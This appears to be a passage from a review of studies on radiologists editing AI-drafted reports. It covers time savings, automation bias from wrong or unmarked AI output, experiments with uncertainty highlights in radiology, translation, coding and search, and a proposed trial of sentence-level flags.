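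Pellegrini and colleagues found no clear change in accuracy, but no radiologist assessed it. Software extracted the main findings from each report and compared them with those in the original report. The F1 score was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. Measures of word overlap rose slightly with AI, but this may only mean that a model trained on such reports led the radiologists to use phrasing typical of them.

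Their system also hid low-confidence suggestions instead of flagging them, leaving the radiologist to write those words unaided. This keeps the least certain text out of the report, so nobody has to correct it. High-confidence errors could still get through, and the study didn't count how many wrong suggestions the radiologists accepted.

### Time saved, and by whom

Most of the studies found that drafts saved time on average. In the CT pilot, median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, the mean fell from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, or 18%, and the saving was similar for X-rays with three or more findings. The *Radiology* study reported the largest relative saving, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, or 42%. Pellegrini and colleagues measured a 7.8% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 16% reduction to a slight increase.

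The averages hide large differences between individual readers. The table shows the change in mean time for each reader in the three smallest studies.

| Study | What the researchers timed | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Opening the case to signing | −44% | −11% | +7% |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | First to last keystroke | −27% | −11% | +9% |
| Hong, Lee and colleagues | Start of image review to finished report | −35% | −20% | – |

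In the CT pilot, one reader accounted for more than the whole net saving in mean time. The third reader's median fell slightly, from 904 to 879 seconds, so a few slow cases probably raised that reader's mean. Reading and rejecting a suggestion also takes time, and in the study by Pellegrini and colleagues, the two readers who saved time accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, while the one who lost time accepted 41%.

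Experience doesn't clearly predict who benefits. The faster of the two neuroradiologists had 25 years of experience and saved more time than the other, who had ten. In Khoobi and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the type of report form affected accuracy and speed more than the reader's experience did.

Pellegrini and colleagues also found that AI helped most with reports that take a long time to write. They divided the reports by how long each had taken without AI. With AI, the slow group became 18% faster and the quick group 13% slower, although the second change could be due to chance. Some of this pattern would appear even if AI had no effect. A report that took unusually long in one session, perhaps because of an interruption, will usually take less time in another, and an unusually quick one will usually take more.

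Radiologists who read faster may be typing less or checking less, and reading time alone doesn't show which. This matters in a second study led by Eun Kyoung Hong at Mass General Brigham, in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. Their reading time fell by about a quarter over the course of the study, from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Over the same period, they accepted a growing share of drafts without revision. According to Radiology Business, the researchers see this as a sign of growing confidence in the AI.

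That confidence may have been justified. The radiologists could have learned which kinds of sentences the model usually gets right and stopped making stylistic changes. They could also have started to check less, as Lijo's model predicts for workers who lower their estimate of the error rate. Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced readers, as the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* showed. Such a study could distinguish the two explanations by planting the same kinds of errors early and late, because readers who had only become more efficient would still catch the late ones.

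## Experiments on wrong AI advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist can accept a wrong suggestion, for example by signing "possible right lower lobe pneumonia" when the lobe is clear, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't mark it. In the invented draft, "There is no pneumothorax" has no flag, so a radiologist may assume that the software has checked it.

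An unflagged wrong sentence can lead to both mistakes, because it is a wrong suggestion with no warning. Most experiments test these mistakes separately, often using advice that the researchers wrote or altered to control when it was wrong.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

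| Readers | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so the drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong advice would account for about 40 of the 60 points.

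An online experiment in 2022 came closer to editing a draft. In it, 220 US physicians, most of them still in training and 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. After opening the image, they saw findings and an impression from a supposed AI system, and could accept, change or discard the text. The text was wrong for about two of the eight X-rays. Physicians made the correct diagnosis 89% of the time when the text was right and 25% when it was wrong. For a patient with a right pneumothorax, 97% of physicians made the correct diagnosis when the text reported the pneumothorax, but 26% did when it reported right lower lobe pneumonia instead. This experiment had no group without advice either.

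Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested real language-model output. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. Some radiologists worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

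When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis, 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 80% if they saw a list, counting only the list's top diagnosis. These figures don't prove that lists are more misleading, because the radiologists were not responding to the same errors. GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

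*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But a resident can make the same mistake without the AI, especially on a hard case, so a match doesn't prove that the advice caused the error.

Experiments that record a diagnosis before and after the AI output avoid this problem. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists saw diagnoses that a language model had derived from the findings in brain MRI reports. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. The published counts imply that they corrected 91% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned 6% of their right ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice overturned pathologists' correct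 first judgements at a similar rate, 7%. These two rates are low partly because the AI was often right, so they don't show how often people follow wrong advice.

Fluent prose might be harder to reject than a bare label because it sounds more certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would have to show some readers a wrong diagnosis as a label and others the same diagnosis as a report sentence.

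### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on an image. A cancer it fails to mark is the closest equivalent of an unflagged error in an AI-drafted report. Alberdi and colleagues tested the effect of such misses in 2004 by giving one group of readers mammograms with CAD output and another group the same mammograms without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* and report their own experiment, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a supposed AI system. In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again, six weeks later, with commercial AI software.

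| Study | Cancers the software missed | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | – | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 4 | 97% | 67% to 79% |
| Taib and colleagues | 14 | 71% | 39% |

All three found drops of 18 to 32 points. In the worked example of flagging, a drop of only 12 points in the catch rate for unflagged errors was enough to cancel the benefit of the flags.

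The figures are less precise than they look. Alberdi and colleagues compared different groups of people. Bernstein and colleagues analyzed five readers' decisions on four missed cancers, a total of 20 decisions per session. Their software also displayed the word "Normal" on the image, rather than showing nothing, and the experimenter read the word aloud.

Taib and colleagues tested the effect of an absent mark more directly, since their software displayed only marks and suspicion scores. However, the readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the AI displayed. That would lower sensitivity and also explain why specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. If the readers also found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI did mark, such a general shift would be likely.

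One result from Bernstein and colleagues suggests that marks may help. In one session, the software also drew a box around the suspicious region of each image it called abnormal. The radiologists missed the four cancers that the software labelled "Normal" in 21% of readings, compared with 33% in the equivalent session without boxes. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the marked images and left more attention for the rest. If flags worked the same way, radiologists would catch more of the unflagged errors. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, and the difference amounts to two or three decisions.

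### Why readers overlook unmarked findings

AI marks change where radiologists look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used eye tracking and found that radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas of a mammogram, spent less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI. Looking more at the marks helps when they are right, but it leaves less time to find a cancer elsewhere. A reader who has dealt with every mark may also feel finished and stop searching early.

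Taib and colleagues also tracked eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The average fixation was also shorter with AI (0.54 versus 0.56 seconds), but the sources differ on which cases this applies to. The meeting abstract reports it for healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the later journal article, reports it for the missed cancers.

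In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, uses the eye-tracking data to explain the missed cancers, writing that the readers' visual search contracted. The measured changes seem too small to be the full explanation, since fixations became about 6% less frequent while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Averages over a whole image could hide a larger change at the tumour, but some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

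That would mean they took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes one such case, in which a physician correctly reported a cancer but withdrew the finding after the software failed to mark it. AI output can also reassure readers without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

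The absence of a flag is more persuasive when errors are rare. People who search for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it, partly because they expect to find nothing. In the earlier example of a draft with five errors in 100 sentences, about 96% of the unflagged sentences were right. After a few weeks of such drafts, a radiologist would have good reason to expect the next unflagged sentence to be right too. The experiments hardly test this, since half of the X-rays in the study by Bernstein and colleagues and two-thirds of the mammograms in the study by Taib and colleagues showed cancer. The absence of a flag could have a stronger effect in routine work than in these experiments.

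Time pressure and difficult checks can increase automation bias. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI's suggestions when they had less time. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which automation bias grew as the output became more complex to verify. Checking "There is no pneumothorax" can require a close look at a faint line, so a hurried radiologist may leave such a sentence unchecked.

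### Readers who resisted wrong advice

Experience can protect readers from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI marks. Among scans that the AI had marked falsely, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the study could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

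It is unclear why the experts in that study resisted wrong AI advice and those in the study by Dratsch and colleagues didn't. The task may matter, because a false aneurysm mark points to one blood vessel that an expert can inspect, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image. AI drafts contain both specific findings, such as the position of a catheter tip, and broader judgements, such as "the heart is mildly enlarged".

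Radiologists can also notice what software leaves out. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* lists 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. But the count excludes cases in which most of the radiologists made the same mistake as the AI, which would show automation bias.

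Some radiologists trust AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, earlier results from the trial had raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with false AI flags and too rarely with correct ones. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls rejecting useful output algorithmic aversion.

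A radiologist who has seen many false flags may stop rechecking flagged sentences but still trust the unflagged ones too much and only skim them. The readers in Taib's study behaved somewhat like this. With AI, they rejected more of its false marks but also missed more of the cancers it hadn't marked.

### From marks on images to flags on sentences

The comparison with CAD works best for omissions. No sentence in the invented draft mentions the nodule, just as CAD puts no mark on a cancer it misses.

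The comparison with CAD is looser for wrong sentences. A radiologist can check every sentence in a draft, whereas a mammogram has no natural list of places to check, so an unflagged error is harder to skip entirely in a draft. But a wrong sentence can also influence what the radiologist sees in the image. CAD experiments don't capture this effect because an unmarked area of a mammogram comes with no text describing it.

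Flags also differ from CAD marks because they warn that the AI's own text may be wrong, whereas CAD marks point to possible disease. Several flags in a draft could make a radiologist doubt the unflagged sentences too. That would make flags safer than CAD marks, but the experiments with CAD marks can't show whether it happens.

A missing flag is also much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when it comes from a sentence score. The software missed 4 of 45 cancers in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues and 14 of 40 in the one by Taib and colleagues. RadFlag left 72% of the wrong sentences in MedVersa's drafts unflagged. Radiologists who knew this figure might rely less on a missing flag, although daily experience with good drafts would lead them to rely on it more.

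### Countermeasures

Pesapane's own experiment gives little support to his advice that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When readers saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the image first, they changed a correct reading to the wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

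Reading the image before the draft may help more with catching omissions, which that experiment didn't test. A radiologist who has already noted a nodule can see that the draft lacks it. Full review includes searching the image anyway, so the main drawback is that the radiologist can't use the draft to guide that search.

Explaining the AI's advice to physicians has had mixed results. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both kinds of error by about half, to 32 and 31 of 180. But the heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, and the adjusted odds ratio for following advice that came first was 0.56, a smaller effect than the odds ratio of about 0.38 from the raw counts. In the online experiment with 220 physicians, some saw a box around the suspicious region and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was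 right, physicians shown boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown examples. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was poor in both groups, at 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether or not it was correct.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.1% to 83.8%. They detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, with and without explanations. If that rate is the sensitivity, specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. A reader can use an explanation to judge a mark, but gets no explanation for a finding the AI left unmarked.

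To test whether record-keeping changes behaviour, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI results would stay on file and in another that they wouldn't. When the AI wrongly called an X-ray abnormal, radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 86.0% of cases if the result would stay on file and in 80.5% if it wouldn't. The rates of missed cancers were 33.0% and 26.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers think radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI system when there is a record of the disagreement. The difference in follow-up scans is only about two decisions out of 40, but it points to a problem for hospitals that want to store flags for later audits.

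There is less evidence for training. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests teaching users how a system reaches its output, showing them its probabilities and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these. In its practice round, ten correct suggestions in a row taught the readers to trust the system. A better practice round would include wrong suggestions, and one for flagging would have to include errors in sentences that the system was confident about and left unflagged.

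Planted test errors would continue that training during routine work. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could put a known error into an unflagged sentence of an occasional draft, tell the radiologist right after the edit whether they caught it, and have the software restore the sentence before anyone signs the report. None of the experiments above tried this with radiologists. A department could also use planted errors to measure directly how often radiologists catch unflagged errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 60% to 48%, it would need about 270 planted errors with flags on and another 270 with flags off.

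## Experiments that show reviewers where the AI is unsure

Apparently, nobody has published an experiment comparing the accuracy of final reports when radiologists edit the same AI drafts with and without uncertainty flags, though such a trial may be under way. For now, the evidence comes from a small test of whether a confidence score agrees with clinicians, an experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, and studies of highlighted text in translation, programming and web search.

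### The nearest test in radiology

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* compared ConRad's report-level confidence with clinicians' ratings of 50 drafts. Under the strict criterion, which required most raters to accept every sentence, the AUROC was 0.610 and the rank correlation 0.10. When the researchers averaged all the ratings for a report, the AUROC was 0.644 and the rank correlation 0.27.

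The paper's abstract describes the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, which is generous for correlations this low. The stricter result also depends on very few acceptable reports. Before training, the model's stated confidence was about 84 percentage points higher than the share of reports that met the strict criterion. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, at most about eight of the 50 reports were acceptable. With so few, a model that was guessing could also get an AUROC of 0.610.

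The raters didn't edit anything, so the test can't show whether seeing a confidence score changes the final report. The test also left out the model's confidence in each sentence, although the raters had scored every sentence.

A newer paper on editable drafts, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), has the same gap because it leaves accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation. Radiologists who could copy and edit the AI-written CT reports said they took 13 minutes per case on average instead of 26 and felt more confident in their decisions.

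### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger test of displaying an AI's uncertainty. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probabilities on screen and sometimes without. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference standard. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

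The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer, but they were no more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range.

This is a reason for caution about flagging, because a probability near 50% is the closest equivalent of a flag in that experiment. The break-even calculation assumed that flags raise the share of flagged errors that radiologists catch from 60% to 90%. If flagged sentences have the same effect as the AI's uncertain predictions, that share could fall instead.

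The comparison is imperfect. Most abnormalities are absent from most X-rays, so "50%" can look like a reason to suspect disease, whereas a flag only marks a sentence for the radiologist to check. The AI in the experiment also wrote no text that could mislead anyone.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

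An ideal reader has b and d equal to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading doesn't already include. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how both mistakes can occur together. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of an opacity at 30%. The AI has reacted to the same shadow, and its prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. Because the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which gives 34%. If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it half weight, the odds double and the probability rises to 46%, which is too high even though the radiologist has underweighted the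 AI.

Sentence flags carry the same risk of double counting. A blurred image can make both the model and the radiologist unsure about the same sentence. The flag then adds little new information, but the radiologist may take it as a second opinion and delete a correct finding.

Lack of preparation doesn't easily explain the mistakes, because the radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy, seen its output for 50 example patients and answered comprehension questions. Payment for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. This favours assigning whole cases to one or the other over showing radiologists uncertain output, at least until radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement better.

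### Who benefits

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same project. On a 100-point scale of error, the effect of AI assistance ranged from about 1.3 points worse for one radiologist to about 1.4 points better for another. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who would benefit. The size of the AI's errors did predict it, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate. A hospital therefore can't assume that flags will help junior radiologists most.

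When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used separate cases for each measurement. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result usually follows an unusually bad one, as mentioned for the slow reports in the study by Pellegrini and colleagues.

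The same problem may affect one result from Agarwal and colleagues, who report that AI helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Ordinary variation between two readings of the same image could explain some of this. The result for the AI's own confidence doesn't have this problem, because the AI's prediction was the same whether or not the radiologist saw it.

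### Translators who edited marked drafts

The closest match to the missing radiology experiment is a translation study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In it, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain drafts, while others saw drafts with highlights based on one of three sources: the translation model's own uncertainty, a separate error detector, or the edits of three earlier translators.

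The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong number. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without. This is the best available evidence that highlighting uncertain text can improve an edited document. But each condition had only six translators, so the difference is at most about 16 corrections out of a possible 78.

The planted errors were also unusually easy for an uncertainty score to find. The researchers inserted them after the model had written its translation, so the score measured the model's uncertainty about words it hadn't chosen. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13. In a radiology draft, the model would make many of its errors again, and a score based on the same model often misses those. Because the highlights covered every planted error, the experiment also can't show how many unmarked errors a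 translator would overlook.

For each highlighting method, Sarti and colleagues checked how much of the highlighted text translators changed when they couldn't see the highlights. Their published ratios also give these figures for the unmarked text.

| Language and source of highlights | Marked text changed: highlights hidden → shown | Unmarked text changed: highlights hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
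| Italian, earlier translators | 18% → 37% | 3% → 8% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 11% → 25% | 4% → 11% |
| Italian, error detector | 14% → 28% | 4% → 14% |
| Dutch, earlier translators | 28% → 26% | 11% → 6% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 22% → 20% | 12% → 8% |
| Dutch, error detector | 28% → 24% | 12% → 7% |

When they saw highlights, the Italian translators changed both the marked and the unmarked text more. The Dutch translators changed the marked text about as much as they did without highlights, but changed the unmarked text a third to almost a half less. The Dutch pattern would make flags harmful in radiology. In the worked example, the benefit of flagging disappeared when reviewers caught one fifth fewer of the unflagged errors (48% instead of 60%).

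These figures measure edits rather than corrected errors, and many of the edits were probably matters of style. Each figure comes from only three translators, and Sarti and colleagues found that individuals varied widely. The Italian group without highlights may have included people who rarely change a draft. Still, the same highlights were associated with opposite behaviour in two groups of professionals, so one radiology department's response would be a poor guide to how others will respond.

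With highlights, two-thirds of the translators worked more slowly on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds worked faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest this is because checking a highlighted medical term takes longer than fixing a highlighted clumsy phrase. Flags in radiology reports would mostly prompt slow checks like those on medical terms.

### Marks that predict edits

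In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 30 programmers corrected AI-written code under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on code the model had assigned a low probability, and highlights on code that other programmers had most often changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
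| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted code left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

The low-probability highlights brought no measurable benefit. They often fell on correct code where the model had many good options, such as the name of a new variable. A model likewise has many good ways to word a radiology finding. Programmers were about 10% faster with highlights on likely edits than with low-probability highlights. The differences in the share of tests passed could be due to chance.

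To make the likely-edit highlights, the researchers gave the same faulty code to other programmers beforehand and marked whatever at least four out of six changed. A hospital wouldn't have such edits for a new report, so it could only approximate this by training a model to predict edits from its radiologists' past corrections.

Such a score is trained on errors that radiologists caught, so it would mostly flag errors they would catch anyway. That may be why the clearest gain in the programming experiment was in speed. To improve accuracy, the training examples would have to include errors that remained in signed reports and were found later, for example on a CT scan.

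There is no sign that the likely-edit highlights led programmers to neglect the unmarked code. When they saw the highlights, they left 87.1% of the unmarked code unchanged. When they saw none, they left 79.3% of all the code unchanged, but that figure includes the faulty pieces that the highlights would have covered. With those pieces removed, the published averages imply that programmers without highlights also left about 87% of the code unchanged.

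Programmers, however, could run tests that revealed errors wherever they were. A radiologist who skims an unflagged sentence gets no such second warning.

### Answers with coloured numbers

The largest benefit appeared in an experiment with a simpler task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to compare cars using a language model. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the other numbers in green.

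The first two comparisons were easy for the model. For the third, the researchers set up the tool so that its first answer would often contain a wrong number, which was marked as low confidence for people who saw colours. The right car was picked by 26% of people who saw plain text, 53% of those shown only red, and 58% of those shown red and green. The colours worked by making people check the answer. Among people who had put the whole comparison into their first question, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text.

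Two features of the experiment make it a poor guide to radiology. The researchers placed the error in a low-confidence number, so the result shows what happens when a flag is in the right place but provides little evidence about confident errors. Checking was also unusually easy, because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for any follow-up question. A radiologist who checks a flagged sentence goes back to the same image, which may be just as ambiguous the second time.

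### How many flags, and how they look

Too many highlights can make people ignore them. One programmer recalled seeing low-probability highlights on every second or third line and dismissed them all as noise. Some translators said the highlights missed so many errors that they stopped using them and checked every sentence instead. Checking every sentence would be a fairly safe response for a radiologist. This suggests that seeing a few unflagged errors early on could help keep radiologists from trusting unflagged text too much.

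The programmers preferred shading to exact percentages, which some found distracting. They also disliked a single score for the whole output, because they couldn't use it to find the uncertain parts. Several wanted to know why a piece of code was highlighted. In a radiology draft, a flag could include a reason, such as "four of ten re-drafts put this effusion on the left", so the radiologist knows what to check.

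Green highlights are harder to justify. In the car experiment, the group that saw both colours did about as well as the group that saw only red, but the tasks contained few confident errors that green could have hidden. In the example of the woman with the catheter, the draft's sentence "There is no pneumothorax" would be green. Radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues missed more cancers when software labelled the X-rays "Normal", and a green sentence could have the same effect.

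People's opinions are a poor way to choose between designs. Most translators with highlights said the marks had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors, although they had corrected more of the planted errors. A hospital that relied on a survey of its radiologists could wrongly reject or keep flags.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial needs to compare drafts without flags, drafts flagged by an uncertainty score, and drafts with the same number of flags placed at random. The random flags show how much of any benefit comes merely from getting reviewers to look twice. Sarti and colleagues calculated how well random highlights would have matched the translators' edits, but they did not show random highlights to anyone.

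Each radiologist should see only one kind of flag, because someone who saw random flags for a week would learn to ignore real ones. Half of the radiologists could get real flags and half random flags, and everyone would also edit a set of drafts without flags. Each radiologist would edit the flagged and unflagged sets in random order. No radiologist would see the same patient twice, but across the group each draft would appear with real flags, with random flags and without flags.

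The errors should come from the drafting model, because invented errors inserted afterwards would attract more flags, as happened in the translation experiment. The researchers could generate many draft reports for archived X-rays and have a panel of specialists list every wrong sentence and omission before the trial starts, using CT scans where they exist. Settling the list in advance matters because, as *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* shows, radiologists disagree about which sentences need changing and which reports leave something out.

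The main outcome would be the number of listed errors left in the final reports. Reviewers who don't know which condition a report came from should count these errors. The other measurements needed for the break-even calculation, such as harmful edits and time, would be secondary outcomes.

The table gives a rough sample size for an 80% chance of detecting each difference. It assumes that radiologists catch 60% of wrong sentences without flags and 90% of flagged ones, and that flags cover 28% of wrong sentences and about 7% of all sentences. The last row instead gives the sample size for detecting a fall in the catch rate for unflagged errors. Sample sizes in the final column are 50% larger because errors read by the same radiologist are not independent.

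| Comparison | Catch rates | Errors needed per condition | With 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flags against no flags | 68% and 60% | 510 | 765 |
| Real flags against random flags | 68% and 62% | 930 | 1,395 |
| Unflagged errors, with and without flags | 48% and 60% | 270 | 405 |

In the evaluation by Sharma and colleagues, 12.3% of drafts contained a wrong sentence. At that rate, 50 radiologists who each edit 125 drafts per condition would together see about 770 such drafts in each condition, which is enough for the first and last rows. With another 50 radiologists for the random flags, the trial would need 100 radiologists and 25,000 readings. Reliably distinguishing real flags from random ones would take about 180 radiologists and 45,000 readings.

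The smaller version is feasible. Agarwal and colleagues collected about 21,000 readings, about 13,000 of them through teleradiology companies, which they paid $7.50 to $13 per reading. At those rates, 25,000 readings would cost roughly $190,000 to $325,000, though editing a full report might cost more than filling in that study's form. Using drafts with more errors could save money, but radiologists who keep finding errors would probably check the unflagged text more carefully than they do in routine work.

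A trial of a few weeks could also miss changes in how much radiologists trust the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Like the growing acceptance of AI drafts at Mass General Brigham, this drop could reflect justified trust or less careful checking. To learn which happens with flags, the researchers should retest the same radiologists with new errors after a year of routine use.

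## Records from clinical practice: time saved, quality and workload

Some hospitals have used AI drafts in routine work for months or years. Their records show how long reports take and how often other radiologists disagree with the final text. These figures come from full review without flags, the practice that flags would have to improve on. The records don't include the catch rates in the break-even condition, because nobody lists the errors in a draft before a radiologist edits it.

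### Five months at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body. Northwestern's 12-hospital system gave it to a limited group of radiologists between November 2023 and April 2024. The model took about three seconds per X-ray, and its draft appeared as editable text in the radiologists' usual reporting software.

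The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using drafts. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays, and no trainee had worked on any of them. The mean documentation time was 159.8 seconds with drafts and 189.2 seconds without, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The range for the saving is about 8 to 51 seconds based on the published margin of error, or 4 to 55 seconds based on the published test statistic. Leaving out any one radiologist made little difference to the result, unlike in the CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues, where one reader accounted for the whole net saving.

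The study was not randomised. Radiologists in the same departments who didn't use the drafts showed no clear change in speed over the period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the result. But the earlier set included consecutive X-rays, while the later set included only those for which the radiologist used the draft. Radiologists who used drafts mainly for straightforward cases would look faster even if the drafts saved no time.

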